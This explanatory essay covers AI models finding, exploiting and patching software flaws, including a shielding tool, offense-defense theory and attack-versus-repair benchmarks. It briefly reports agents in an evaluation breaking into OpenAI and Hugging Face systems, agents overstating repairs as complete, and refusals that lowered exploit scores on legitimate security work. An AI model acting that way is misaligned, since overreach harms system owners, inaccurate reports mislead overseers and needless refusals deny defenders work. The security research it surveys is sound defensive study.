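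OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo on 23 November 2026. The tool temporarily protects running Linux systems with "shields", small programs that each block the behaviour a particular flaw depends on, without a restart. Otherwise, a service can stay exposed for days or weeks while its owners test and install the patch, as Zorz (2026) explains in *Linux patches can take weeks, and OpenAI and Cisco built Shirudo*. Blocking everything suspicious could take the service offline, because an attack and a legitimate request may use the same Linux operation, according to OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Geller (2026) in *OpenAI, Cisco debut tool that lets AI agents safely block vulnerability exploitation*.

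Shirudo's designers try to limit this danger by testing each shield before it blocks anything. The security team can watch how the shield would affect the application, and an operator must approve it before it goes live. According to Cisco, as cited in The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026), the shield starts blocking only when there is evidence that it is safe and comes off when the real patch arrives. Shirudo also checks each shield's digital signature before loading it, and a security chip records which shields operators have added or removed.

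The published evidence that this works is one controlled test. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote a shield against a flaw in Java known as Java4Shell, and the team attached it to a running copy of Elasticsearch, a search program. The shield stopped the attack and Elasticsearch kept running. Zorz notes that Shirudo's developers also ran the test and chose its conditions. The test doesn't show how often a shield would block legitimate requests on a busy system with many different users, the failure operators have most reason to fear.

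Shirudo also involves proofs of concept, because the system reproduces the exploit and confirms that it works before building a shield. A model that refuses to work with exploits would therefore be of little use for this kind of temporary repair, even if it were excellent at writing shields.

A shared shield may reveal a flaw, just as a patch can. It blocks the specific behaviour that the flaw depends on, so a knowledgeable reader could probably work backwards to the flaw. A digital signature shows who made the shield but doesn't hide its contents. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants teams to share their protections so that others don't have to start from scratch. That makes good sense once a flaw is public, but sharing a shield for an undisclosed flaw could give attackers a clue before a permanent patch exists.

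Operators also have to prepare for Shirudo in advance. In production, it needs a suitable security chip and a modified Linux kernel, and installing the kernel normally means restarting the machine. An organisation that is slow to patch may also be slow to do this.

A sensible developer would let the model propose a repair but leave the decision to install it to someone responsible for the system. Banning the proposal would stop even operators who intended to test the repair first.

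### When the broken program is an attack tool

Programmers use "fix" for any program that doesn't work, including one built to do harm. If a criminal's ransomware fails to encrypt a victim's files, debugging it helps complete the attack. Anthropic prohibits this in Fable 5, although it allows ordinary debugging.

It makes sense to let a model find mistakes in malware but not repair them. Mistakes in ransomware, for example, sometimes let victims recover their files without paying, and repairing them would help the criminals. Repair is riskier in this case only because the program's owner is the attacker. Anthropic's list is consistent with this, since it allows users to take malware apart to study it.

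A request to fix a broken exploit is harder to judge. Many AI-written exploits fail, so a model that repaired them could help an attacker a great deal. But a security team whose proof of concept has stopped working may send the same code and ask for the same help. Under its arrangement, OpenAI would presumably treat the two differently only if it could tell them apart by their accounts.

Tools for authorised attack tests raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. ARTEX is an open-source AI tool of this kind, and Markovic reports an FBI warning that attackers have used it since at least August 2026 against banks, hospitals, government bodies and others. Fixing a bug in ARTEX helps both the security professionals it was meant for and the attackers who use it. A rule based on the word "fix" is no help here, so the developer has to consider what the program does and who will probably use the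 repaired version.

### What happens if the flaw stays open

Withholding a patch doesn't remove the flaw, and other people may find it, as a second team did with Heartbleed. OpenAI makes this point in both of its programmes for defenders. *Patch the Planet* says that discovery alone doesn't protect users. For Daybreak, OpenAI argues that defenders everywhere need models that can find and fix flaws before attackers abuse them. OpenAI sells such models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

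Attackers don't always wait for a patch. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which Markovic cites, reports 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. One month could be unusual, but Google also found that disclosures and exploits had nearly doubled between January and August. Keeping quiet about a flaw therefore looks like an increasingly poor way to keep it from attackers.

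A rule that let a model find flaws but not fix them would make this problem worse. The model would keep adding to the list of known flaws, while people had to write every patch by hand. The list would be worth stealing, because it would show where many unrepaired flaws are. Small teams would fall behind first. OpenAI cites an estimate that open-source code makes up 70% to 90% of modern software, and says that small groups with little time or money maintain many of the critical projects.

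The case for holding back a patch is stronger when the flaw would be very hard for anyone else to find and few people would install the repair. Some old devices may never receive an update, so publishing a patch for them could reveal the flaw to attackers while protecting hardly anyone. Even then, the maintainers can prepare a patch privately and publish it when it will do the most good. The patch can be ready much sooner if a model helps them write it.

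## What decides whether knowledge of a flaw helps attackers or defenders more?

Keeping a flaw secret and publishing its patch can both lead to break-ins. Which does less harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the information. Specialists call this the offense-defense balance. The term comes from military studies, where it means how easy it is to attack compared with defending.

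*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what decides whether knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, with a focus on AI research that people might misuse. In 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2, and both OpenAI and its critics borrowed arguments from the older debate over publishing software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted to know when those arguments hold, so they compared software flaws with viruses, locks and nuclear weapons.

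### Four factors, applied to a finding and to a patch

Whether knowledge of a flaw helps attackers or defenders more depends most on whether attackers would have it anyway, whether each side can use it, whether a fix exists, and how fast the fix spreads.

If attackers already know about a flaw or would soon discover it, being told about it helps them little. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this was often true of software, because there is a constant supply of flaws and finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. The harder a flaw is to find, the more an attacker gains from being told about it. A public patch can reveal the flaw to attackers who would never have found it, but wherever someone installs the patch, attackers who had already found the flaw can no longer exploit it.

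Shevlane and Dafoe reject one version of the argument that attackers would have the knowledge anyway. Researchers sometimes defend a risky publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that earlier work already contains most of it. If everyone reasons this way, nobody holds back, so researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5, that other models could find the same flaws, resembles the argument they reject. The defence is stronger if nobody can withdraw the other models than if each developer could still hold back and is only citing its rivals.

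Knowledge of a flaw most helps people who can use it but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". It excludes the best attackers, who don't need to be told about the flaw, and the least skilled, who can't turn a description of it into an exploit. Ready-made exploit code widens the zone to include people with hardly any skill, and a model that writes exploits on request presumably does the same. Defenders can use a patch much more easily than a description of the flaw, because an administrator can install a patch without understanding it, while only someone who knows the code can turn a description into a repair. An attacker who has only the patch must first work out the flaw from it.

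Knowledge of a flaw helps defenders much less if no fix exists. Shevlane and Dafoe observed that programmers can often write a patch within weeks that completely removes a software flaw. By contrast, when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. A working patch avoids this problem because it is itself the fix.

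The last factor, how fast the fix spreads, matters far more for a patch than for a finding, because a patch has to reach everyone who runs the code, while a finding has to reach only the people who maintain it. The owner of a website can fix it for all visitors at once, and much downloaded software updates itself, but someone has to update other systems by hand.

Knowledge of a flaw helps defenders more when it goes privately to maintainers who can repair the code, and a patch helps them more when it installs automatically. Attackers gain more when an anonymous user learns of a flaw that hardly anyone else could have found, or when a public patch reaches few of the machines that need it. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch. They were more doubtful about publishing AI research, because its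 misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice, that software patches can't fix.

A model that finds software flaws doesn't fit either case exactly. Each flaw is ordinary, but a developer who lets the public use the model to look for flaws is making a decision about thousands of them, most still undiscovered.

### What happens when everyone searches more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked who gains when both sides search harder. Suppose a program contains N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. Attackers profit only from flaws that defenders have missed. If both sides find flaws at random, attackers can expect this many zero-days:

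A × (N − D) / N

When attackers and defenders search equally hard for flaws, more searching helps attackers at first and defenders later. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers have 9 zero-days, because defenders will probably have found only one of the attackers' 10. If each side finds 50, attackers have 25. The number then falls to 9 when each side finds 90, and to zero when each finds all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to building a wall along a border, because a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it.

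They give four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern. For software flaws, these are:

- A flaw that defenders have found is no longer of any use to attackers.
- With enough effort, defenders can find practically every flaw.
- With less effort, they miss some that attackers find.
- The danger as a whole comes from the flaws that defenders missed, and disappears when there are none.

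The formula also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding during the search. Because of these new flaws, Garfinkel and Dafoe expected defenders to win decisively only if their tools could find most flaws faster than new ones appeared.

Searches are not really random either, and attackers and defenders who use similar tools will tend to find the same flaws. This helps defenders because each shared discovery removes a zero-day. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated searching unclear. Today both sides can use the same few families of AI models, so their discoveries may overlap more than those of human searchers did.

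The formula counts zero-days, but an attacker may need only one. *Core Collapse* (2026), from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, describes a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs", meaning that it happens if any one path into a system works, but a path works only if every step along it does. A fall from 25 zero-days to 9 is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. But defenders can close a path by blocking a single step, so they don't have to fix every flaw along it.

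*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes the simpler objection that the result is relevant only if companies invest in defence. If they spend nothing, any effort gives attackers the advantage, however good the available tools are. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) questions whether it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, since the goal is to push it towards defence either way. That is sensible advice for an AI developer, which can't change how many flaws exist but can influence who searches first and how quickly they can make repairs.

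### Does finding flaws make software safer?

The case for finding flaws assumes that each repair leaves noticeably fewer for attackers. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), doubted this. He imagined a researcher who is the first to discover a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the maker publishes a patch, and attackers break into machines whose owners are slow to install it. Rescorla called the cost of these break-ins C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. The attacker then exploits it secretly for a while, at a cost of C_priv, before the flaw becomes public and the cost C_pub follows anyway. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if

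p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If p is 10%, the secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones. Rescorla thought this unlikely, because heavy use of a secret exploit tends to expose it.

He then tried to estimate p from a public database of flaws. If a program were running out of flaws, the rate of new discoveries should fall as it aged. He saw no clear fall in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 or Red Hat Linux 7.0. Even with assumptions that favoured disclosure, the fastest decline he could find gave flaws a half-life of about two and a half years (elsewhere the paper gives three and a half). He concluded that the evidence didn't justify the effort spent on finding flaws, but he called the data poor and didn't claim to have proved the effort useless. Faster patching would change his answer, because it lowers C_pub.

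Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered him with better data on one system. They studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers were known for their attention to security. They used the code's history to find when each flaw had entered. Of the 140 flaws they counted, 87 were already there when the study period began. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. The researchers estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end.

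This is good evidence that the number of flaws left in a program can shrink, but the process was slow. Half of the old flaws that people reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so part of the fall in reports may reflect waning interest. Having fewer flaws left also doesn't settle Rescorla's main question, which was whether disclosure prevented more break-ins than it caused.

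Later work mostly supports Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became less vulnerable with time, although today's developers didn't necessarily write more secure code. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) reports that finding and patching flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, made flaws harder for attackers to find. Firefox and Chromium are well maintained and many people search them for flaws, so the result may not extend to neglected software.

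Rescorla and his critics may also have reached different conclusions because they considered different amounts of searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that their formula supports his conclusion when there is little searching, because attackers and defenders each find flaws that the other has missed. Searching takes far less effort with AI models than it did in 2004, which weakens his case for putting that effort elsewhere.

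### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Much of the disagreement is about Rescorla's p, the chance that someone else finds the same flaw. Researchers call this rediscovery, and their estimates differ widely. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 serious flaws and counted those that at least two independent parties had reported. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the phone system Android. An earlier version of the study had given higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because Google's automatic testing system had filed many of the duplicate Chrome reports.

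Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND found a much lower rate in a private collection of zero-day exploits. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the chance that someone else would discover a flaw in the collection and make it public was 5.7% within a year and less than 1% within 90 days, and the exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. This weakens one of Rescorla's assumptions, since he had cited an estimate that secret flaws leak after about a month. Careful attackers can apparently keep an exploit working for years, so the harm from secret attacks may be greater than he thought.

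The two studies measured different things. RAND's collection was small and possibly unusual, and its owners had picked flaws they could exploit. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported to the software's maker, and could count a second report only until the patch came out. Their records were also incomplete. For example, OpenSSL's list credits only Neel Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so their figures omit the best-known case of rediscovery. A developer would most like to know how often criminals find a flaw that a defender already knows about, but neither study measured this.

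Both studies also date from 2017, before models could search code on a large scale. If many people now give the same program to similar models, rediscovery has probably become more common. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that 37% of the findings in a review of the company's own systems were duplicates, which may be a sign of this. But those findings came from one organisation, so they don't show how often people with no connection to each other find the same flaw.

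### How the answer depends on the speed of patching

A small calculation shows why the speed of patching matters. Suppose someone knows of 100 flaws and can either keep them all secret for a year or have patches published immediately. The unit of harm is the "flaw-month", one month in which attackers know about one flaw while machines are still open to it.

At the Android rate, someone else finds about 22 of the 100 flaws within the year. If everyone who finds one is an attacker, as Rescorla assumed for the worst case, secrecy leads to at most 22 × 12, or about 264, flaw-months of exposure. That maximum applies if they find all 22 on the first day. Publishing reveals all 100 flaws to attackers, but the exposure lasts only until people install the patches. If this takes one month, the exposure is 100 flaw-months. At RAND's rate of 5.7%, the maximum under secrecy falls to about 68.

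| Time until everyone has installed the patches | Harm from publishing | Better choice at the Android rate | Better choice at RAND's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | About 25 flaw-months | Publish | Publish |
| One month | 100 flaw-months | Publish | Keep secret |
| Six months | 600 flaw-months | Keep secret | Keep secret |

The two choices are equally harmful when patches take about eleven weeks to spread at the Android rate, or about three weeks at RAND's.

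The calculation overstates the case for secrecy in some ways. It covers only one year, after which others can still find the secret flaws, while the patched ones are mostly gone. It also assumes that attackers can exploit every published flaw and that no machine is patched early, whereas many of the sites vulnerable to Heartbleed were patched within two days. On the other hand, a public flaw attracts many more attackers than a secret one, which favors secrecy. The table therefore can't be used to judge any particular flaw, but it shows that two people who agree on the rediscovery rate can still disagree about publishing if one is thinking of phones and the other of factory equipment.

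A model's user may not be able to keep a flaw secret anyway. The researcher in Rescorla's example can decide to say nothing, but an AI developer that blocks a finding can't stop someone else from discovering the same flaw with another tool.

### The defender's window

OpenAI cites this problem as a reason for defenders to act quickly. In *The Defender's Window* (2026), Brockman wrote that earlier in the year the company had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders. Other companies had since released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the best. During those few months, the "defender's window", defenders can use the strongest models to fix old flaws before attackers have tools as good. OpenAI adds that defenders can give a model direct access to their own code, which outsiders often lack.

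A head start for defenders changes Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation, because defenders no longer search at the same time as attackers. In the program with 100 flaws, suppose defenders find and patch 80 before attackers start. If attackers then find 50 of the 100 at random, they can expect 10 to be zero-days, compared with 25 if defenders had patched only 50. A head start could therefore get defenders past the stage at which more searching helps attackers.

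An organisation with enough people and models can fix flaws quickly. OpenAI says it mobilised more than 250 people for its own security drive and closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day, but few defenders have such resources. Repair can also take longer than discovery, even for a simple website. When Brockman had a publicly available model check his personal site, it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes and took about an hour to fix them, though many probably weren't exploitable on their own.

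In the long term, the argument depends on new code containing fewer flaws. Brockman writes that OpenAI is starting to train models to write much more secure code than people can, and that the models' skill at mathematical proof could help verify that software is safe. If this works, it would remove one of the theory's main weaknesses, its assumption that no new flaws arrive.

### Models that no policy reaches

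Open-weight models limit what any refusal can achieve. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't add a classifier, check who is using it or take it back. If such a model can find a flaw, a company that stops its own model from finding the same flaw does little except give attackers a reason to switch models. Defenders can switch too, but an ordinary maintainer may not have the time or equipment to run a large model.

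This is a strong argument against refusing to find easy flaws. It is weaker for flaws that only the best closed models can find, because refusing may keep those flaws from attackers for a few months. How much the delay helps depends on how defenders use it. If the refusal also keeps them from finding or fixing the flaw, they may be no better prepared when an open-weight model can find it too.

OpenAI warns that AI agents can already run long attacks by abusing open-weight models, but doesn't report how often this happens. Brockman's main example instead involved OpenAI's own models. During an evaluation, a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, by combining previously unknown flaws with login details leaked online. Brockman saw this as a preview of what typical attackers will be able to do in the coming months.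 Withholding hard-to-find flaws would block only some of their methods, since they can use leaked login details without any new flaw.

### When repair can't keep up

Garfinkel and Dafoe's first condition, that a flaw is useless to attackers once defenders have found it, fails if nobody has time to repair the flaw. Suppose both sides find 90 of the 100 flaws but defenders patch only 40 of theirs. If only the patched flaws count as closed in the formula, attackers can use 54 flaws instead of 9. Defenders then gain little from better searching until they can also repair faster.

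After a patch is written, it still has to be installed. OpenAI used models to write all the patches in its security drive, but it found in follow-up checks that some patches engineers had accepted into the code were not running on its machines. If OpenAI has this problem, a small hospital or water company is likely to have it much worse.

Some systems rarely get updates. A RAND report on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons found that minor software updates came out every 20 days on average for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems, which run machinery in places such as factories. Owners may then take more time to install them. By the earlier calculation, a wait of 178 days would make immediate publication the worse choice at either rediscovery rate, unless the owners could protect the equipment another way.

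The forum post *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* predicts that AI will make code much more secure in the long run, but that slow updates and old systems will leave users badly exposed for a while. That period doesn't end for a device that will never receive another update. Its owner can disconnect it, put other protection in front of it or replace it, but needs to know about the flaw to choose among these options. Knowing about a flaw may therefore help defenders who can't use a patch.

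## What happens when models attack and repair the same flaws?

Researchers can measure how well AI models attack and defend software by giving the same flaw to an attacker, which must write an exploit, and a defender, which must write a patch. Both are usually AI agents, meaning models combined with software that lets them read files, run commands and keep working without help. If agents always found it easier to exploit flaws than to fix them, or the reverse, a developer could start from that difference when writing its rules. So far, which task is easier has depended on the flaw, the agent and how carefully the researchers checked the patches.

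### One flaw, two tasks

In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 209 published flaws in the way programs use memory, the same family as Heartbleed. Each agent was asked to exploit every flaw and, in a separate task, to repair it, with the same information about the crash both times. An attack succeeded if it produced visible signs of an exploit, and a repair succeeded if the patched program could still be built and no longer showed those signs.

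| Model and the software running it | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repairs minus attacks, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 | +6.7 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

The intervals are wide partly because the 209 flaws come from only 46 code repositories. Flaws in the same program tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 209 unrelated flaws would. To account for this, the researchers drew a random sample of repositories 100,000 times, keeping each repository's flaws together, and recalculated the difference each time. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the whole interval is below zero, which is good evidence that these agents attacked better than they repaired. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the interval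 includes zero, so its lead in repair may be due to chance.

GPT-5.3-Codex also looks better for defenders only because it was a worse attacker, not because it wrote better patches. It repaired three fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 and exploited 40 fewer. A developer could produce the same effect by training a model to refuse attacks, without improving its repairs.

The type of flaw mattered too. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11.

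A model may have seen the official patch for a published flaw during training, so Heldt and colleagues built five more environments without public solutions. Four contained flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that were still unpatched. The fifth contained a protocol variant they had constructed. Seven agents had up to three hours for each task, and the researchers wrote programs to grade the results from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

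Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments (0.50 against 0.33, and 0.38 against 0.32). Attack scores were higher in the other three, where repair averaged 0 in two and 0.08 in the third. Results varied just as much between agents. Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. In two more environments, which tested weaknesses in cryptography, repair scores were higher by 0.60 and 0.20.

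These scores show which tasks an agent struggled with, but a 0.5 for attack doesn't represent the same skill as a 0.5 for repair. A repair has to stop the exploit and keep the program working, while an attack doesn't have to keep it working. The researchers also set separate criteria for partial credit in each task, and they have kept the details private to avoid revealing undisclosed flaws. The 209 published flaws allow a simpler comparison because each attempt either passed or failed. But the repair criteria there didn't include whether the program still worked, so some of the repairs counted as successful may have broken something.

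An average over five environments can also depend heavily on which ones are included, and the researchers chose software they knew well rather than a random sample. When they ran GPT-6 Sol on the same environments, repair was 0.07 ahead of attack over 15 pairs of tasks. With one environment left out, attack was ahead by 0.17.

### When the agent has to find the flaw first

In the tests above, the agents already knew something about the flaw. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) made finding a flaw a separate task. It includes 25 real software systems with 40 flaws, for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. To pass the detection task, an agent had to find a flaw and write an exploit that worked on the current version of the program but failed on a patched one. For the exploit and patch tasks, the agent received a description of the flaw.

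One of the systems, Lunary, let a user delete another organisation's project because the code never checked who owned it. An agent fixed this by adding one condition to the line that deletes projects. The researchers accepted a patch if their own exploit no longer worked and the system still passed its routine checks.

With up to three attempts at each task, the eight agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 12.5% on detection, 32.5% to 67.5% on exploits and 35% to 90% on patches. OpenAI's o3 model patched 90% of the flaws in Codex, the company's coding tool, but only 35% in a simpler setup the researchers built. Its exploit scores were much closer, at 47.5% and 37.5%. Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that Codex's tools for reading and editing files help with patches more than with exploits. Refusals may also have lowered the exploit score in Codex, where o3 refused 14.1% of the time. It hardly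 ever refused in the simpler setup.

The order was different in a test of smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes separate tasks for detecting, patching and exploiting flaws that human auditors had found in these contracts. At launch, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The best agent at detection, Opus 4.6, found 45.6%. OpenAI says an agent in the exploit task has a clear goal and can keep trying until it drains the funds. In the detection task, agents sometimes stopped after finding one problem. A patch also had to preserve everything the contract was meant to do.

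However, EVMbench's three scores don't cover the same flaws. The exploit task used a selected group of 24, while the detection task used all 120, so part of the gap between 72% and 45.6% may come from the selection. OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that reviewed the data, also reported at least four flaws that EVMbench labels as high severity but nobody could exploit in practice.

Much of the difficulty of patching these contracts lay in finding the flaw. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) cites the original study's finding that GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken. Hints also raised one agent's exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. Heldt and colleagues' hints, which pointed to a place in the code, helped less reliably, raising repair scores in three of their five environments and making no difference in the other two.

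Peng and colleagues doubted OpenAI's conclusion that finding flaws is the main obstacle for an attacker. They collected 22 real thefts that happened after every model they tested was released, so the thefts could not have been in the training data. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that the researchers could grade. But when five agents each tried to attack all 22 contracts for profit, with six hours per attempt, all 110 attempts failed. The agents often failed to work out how a contract depended on others, or couldn't combine the many steps of a theft. All of the models dated from February 2026 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about what models can do now, but they do show that a high exploit score on selected flaws may not carry over to real targets.

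A larger test, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), compared fixing a known flaw with finding and fixing an unknown one, using 920 past flaws from 139 open-source projects. In one version, the agent received a record of a crash and the input that caused it. In the other, it received only the code and had to find a flaw, prove it by causing a crash, and repair it without breaking the project's tests.

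| Model | Repaired a flaw when given the crash | Found, proved and repaired a flaw unaided |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Opus 4.6 without a spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% |

Finding and proving a flaw was much harder than patching it. GPT-5.4 found and proved a flaw in 67.9% of the tasks and produced an acceptable patch in nearly all of those. The flaw was often different from the one the researchers had in mind, as the model's patch stopped the original crash in only 22.2% of all tasks. A user who asks for an open-ended fix may therefore learn of flaws that nobody has catalogued.

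### Finding and repairing every instance

The test closest to a "fix this code" request is *CWE-bench* by Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026). They inserted new flaws into real open-source projects to create 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. The agent received the code and a description of the system and the threats it faced, but no information about the kind of flaw, its location or how many places it affected.

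An attacker needs to exploit only one of those places, but the defender has to repair them all. In the researchers' example, a file server has several functions that let outsiders read files they shouldn't. An agent that repairs all but one of the functions leaves the server open. It also can't just switch off downloads, because that would make the server useless. To pass, a patch had to block the researchers' exploits, and the program still had to pass tests of its normal behavior.

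Claude Opus 5.5 did best among eleven agents, passing 67.1% of its attempts and solving 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries. Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra came within three percentage points of it on single attempts. Of the 250 tasks, 230 were solved by at least one agent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 57.6% of its attempts at an average cost of four cents, compared with $1.85 for Opus 5.5.

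CWE-bench has no attack task, so it can't show whether agents are better at attack or repair. It also counts attempts blocked by a safety filter as failures, which may make some models look less capable than they are. Its flaws were planted, as in Amazon's test of Fable 5, and may be easier to find than others. However, CWE-bench's researchers checked the tasks by hand and designed them so that a memorised patch would fail.

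The results still help in judging a rule that allows open-ended fixes. Agents can now complete such requests more often than not, at least on flaws like these. They probably find part of the problem more often than the pass rates suggest, because an agent that repairs four of five vulnerable places fails the test but still shows the user those four.

### How good are the patches?

Most of these repair scores depend on whether a patch stops an exploit the researchers already had. A patch can stop that exploit without fixing the flaw. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using 213 flaws in C and C++ programs.

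The researchers first ran the original proof of concept against each agent's patch. They then generated many variations on it, along with harmless inputs, and compared the patched program's output with that of a carefully checked repair. They also ran the project's own tests. Averaged over eleven agents, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original proof of concept, but only 45.3% of the tasks passed every check. For the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the figures were 97.2% and 59.2%. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased that agent's score by only about two points.

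A typical failure involved mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. Because of a wrong number in one part of mruby, it sometimes failed to bundle a long list of values together, and another part later crashed because the bundle was missing. The developers corrected the number, while the agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped the reported crash, but similar commands could still cause one, and in some cases the program would now give a wrong answer without warning. Of GPT-5.6 Sol's rejected patches that stopped the proof of concept, half were incomplete local checks like this one. Other patches removed the faulty feature or rejected valid input.

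Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause was somewhere other than the point of the crash, so models may do better on ordinary flaws. But some older tests probably overstate the quality of AI-written patches. On an earlier benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely resembled the developers' published patches, which suggests that the models were partly reproducing memorized fixes.

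People also write faulty patches. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the flaw completely and 5% introducing a new one. That sample was not chosen to be difficult, so a direct comparison with PatchBench would be unfair to the models. Still, the finding means that an official patch isn't a perfect standard for judging an agent's work.

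Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2Patch*, describe an official patch that stayed incomplete for more than nine years. Attackers could make a Java library called plexus-utils unpack files outside the intended folder. In 2016 its developers added a check that a file's path began with the intended folder's path. But if that folder was called "target", a path into a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" also passed the check, so files could still end up there. The developers closed this gap in 2025.

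To catch such gaps, P2Patch has one agent attack another agent's patches. If the attacking agent finds a new way to exploit the same flaw, the repairing agent must block both that exploit and the original. In tests on 101 known flaws, the attacking agent found a new exploit in 41% of runs after the patch had stopped the original one. Iranmanesh and colleagues then tested the final patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. P2Patch's patches blocked 84.7% of the attacks that the official fix could stop, compared with 78.1% for patches from a single repair attempt with Claude Code. They also blocked 62.5% of the attacks that the official fix missed, compared with 42.1% for the single attempt.

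This is the best evidence here that the ability to exploit flaws also improves repair. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military research agency DARPA until 2025, the organisers also tested each team's patches against every team's exploits (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). In the semifinal, a team had needed its own proof of the flaw, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at finding flaws.

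Heldt and colleagues also let attacking and defending agents take turns on the same software. In 117 rounds, the defender changed the code and the attacker then responded. The attacker won 115 of them, but it could read the new patch and also won if the patch broke the program or prevented it from being built. The researchers checked the patches closely in only five of these rounds, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins involved a way around a working patch. The rounds also continued from one another, so they are much weaker evidence than 117 separate trials.

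A separate count of the defenders' work avoids part of this problem. The researchers looked at 524 periods in which the original exploit had stopped working and nobody changed the code between tests. In 92 of them, about 18%, at least one other exploit succeeded. Some of these periods covered unfinished work, so the figure isn't the failure rate of final patches, but it does show that stopping the first exploit doesn't prove that the flaw is gone.

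The agents' own reports are a poor substitute for these tests. In Heldt and colleagues' nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 attempts with known scores, but nine of those attempts scored below full marks. The researchers did not conclude that the agents were trying to deceive anyone.

### Do the scores rank the three tasks by risk?

The tests don't support a fixed ranking of finding, exploiting and fixing. Even the order of success changes from one test to another.

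| Test and model | Finding | Exploiting | Fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, o3 in Codex | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| EVMbench at launch, GPT-5.3-Codex | Best agent (Opus 4.6): 45.6% | 72% | 41.5% |
| Heldt and colleagues, GPT-5.5 on published flaws | Not tested | 96% | 85% |
| Heldt and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex on published flaws | Not tested | 77% | 84% |

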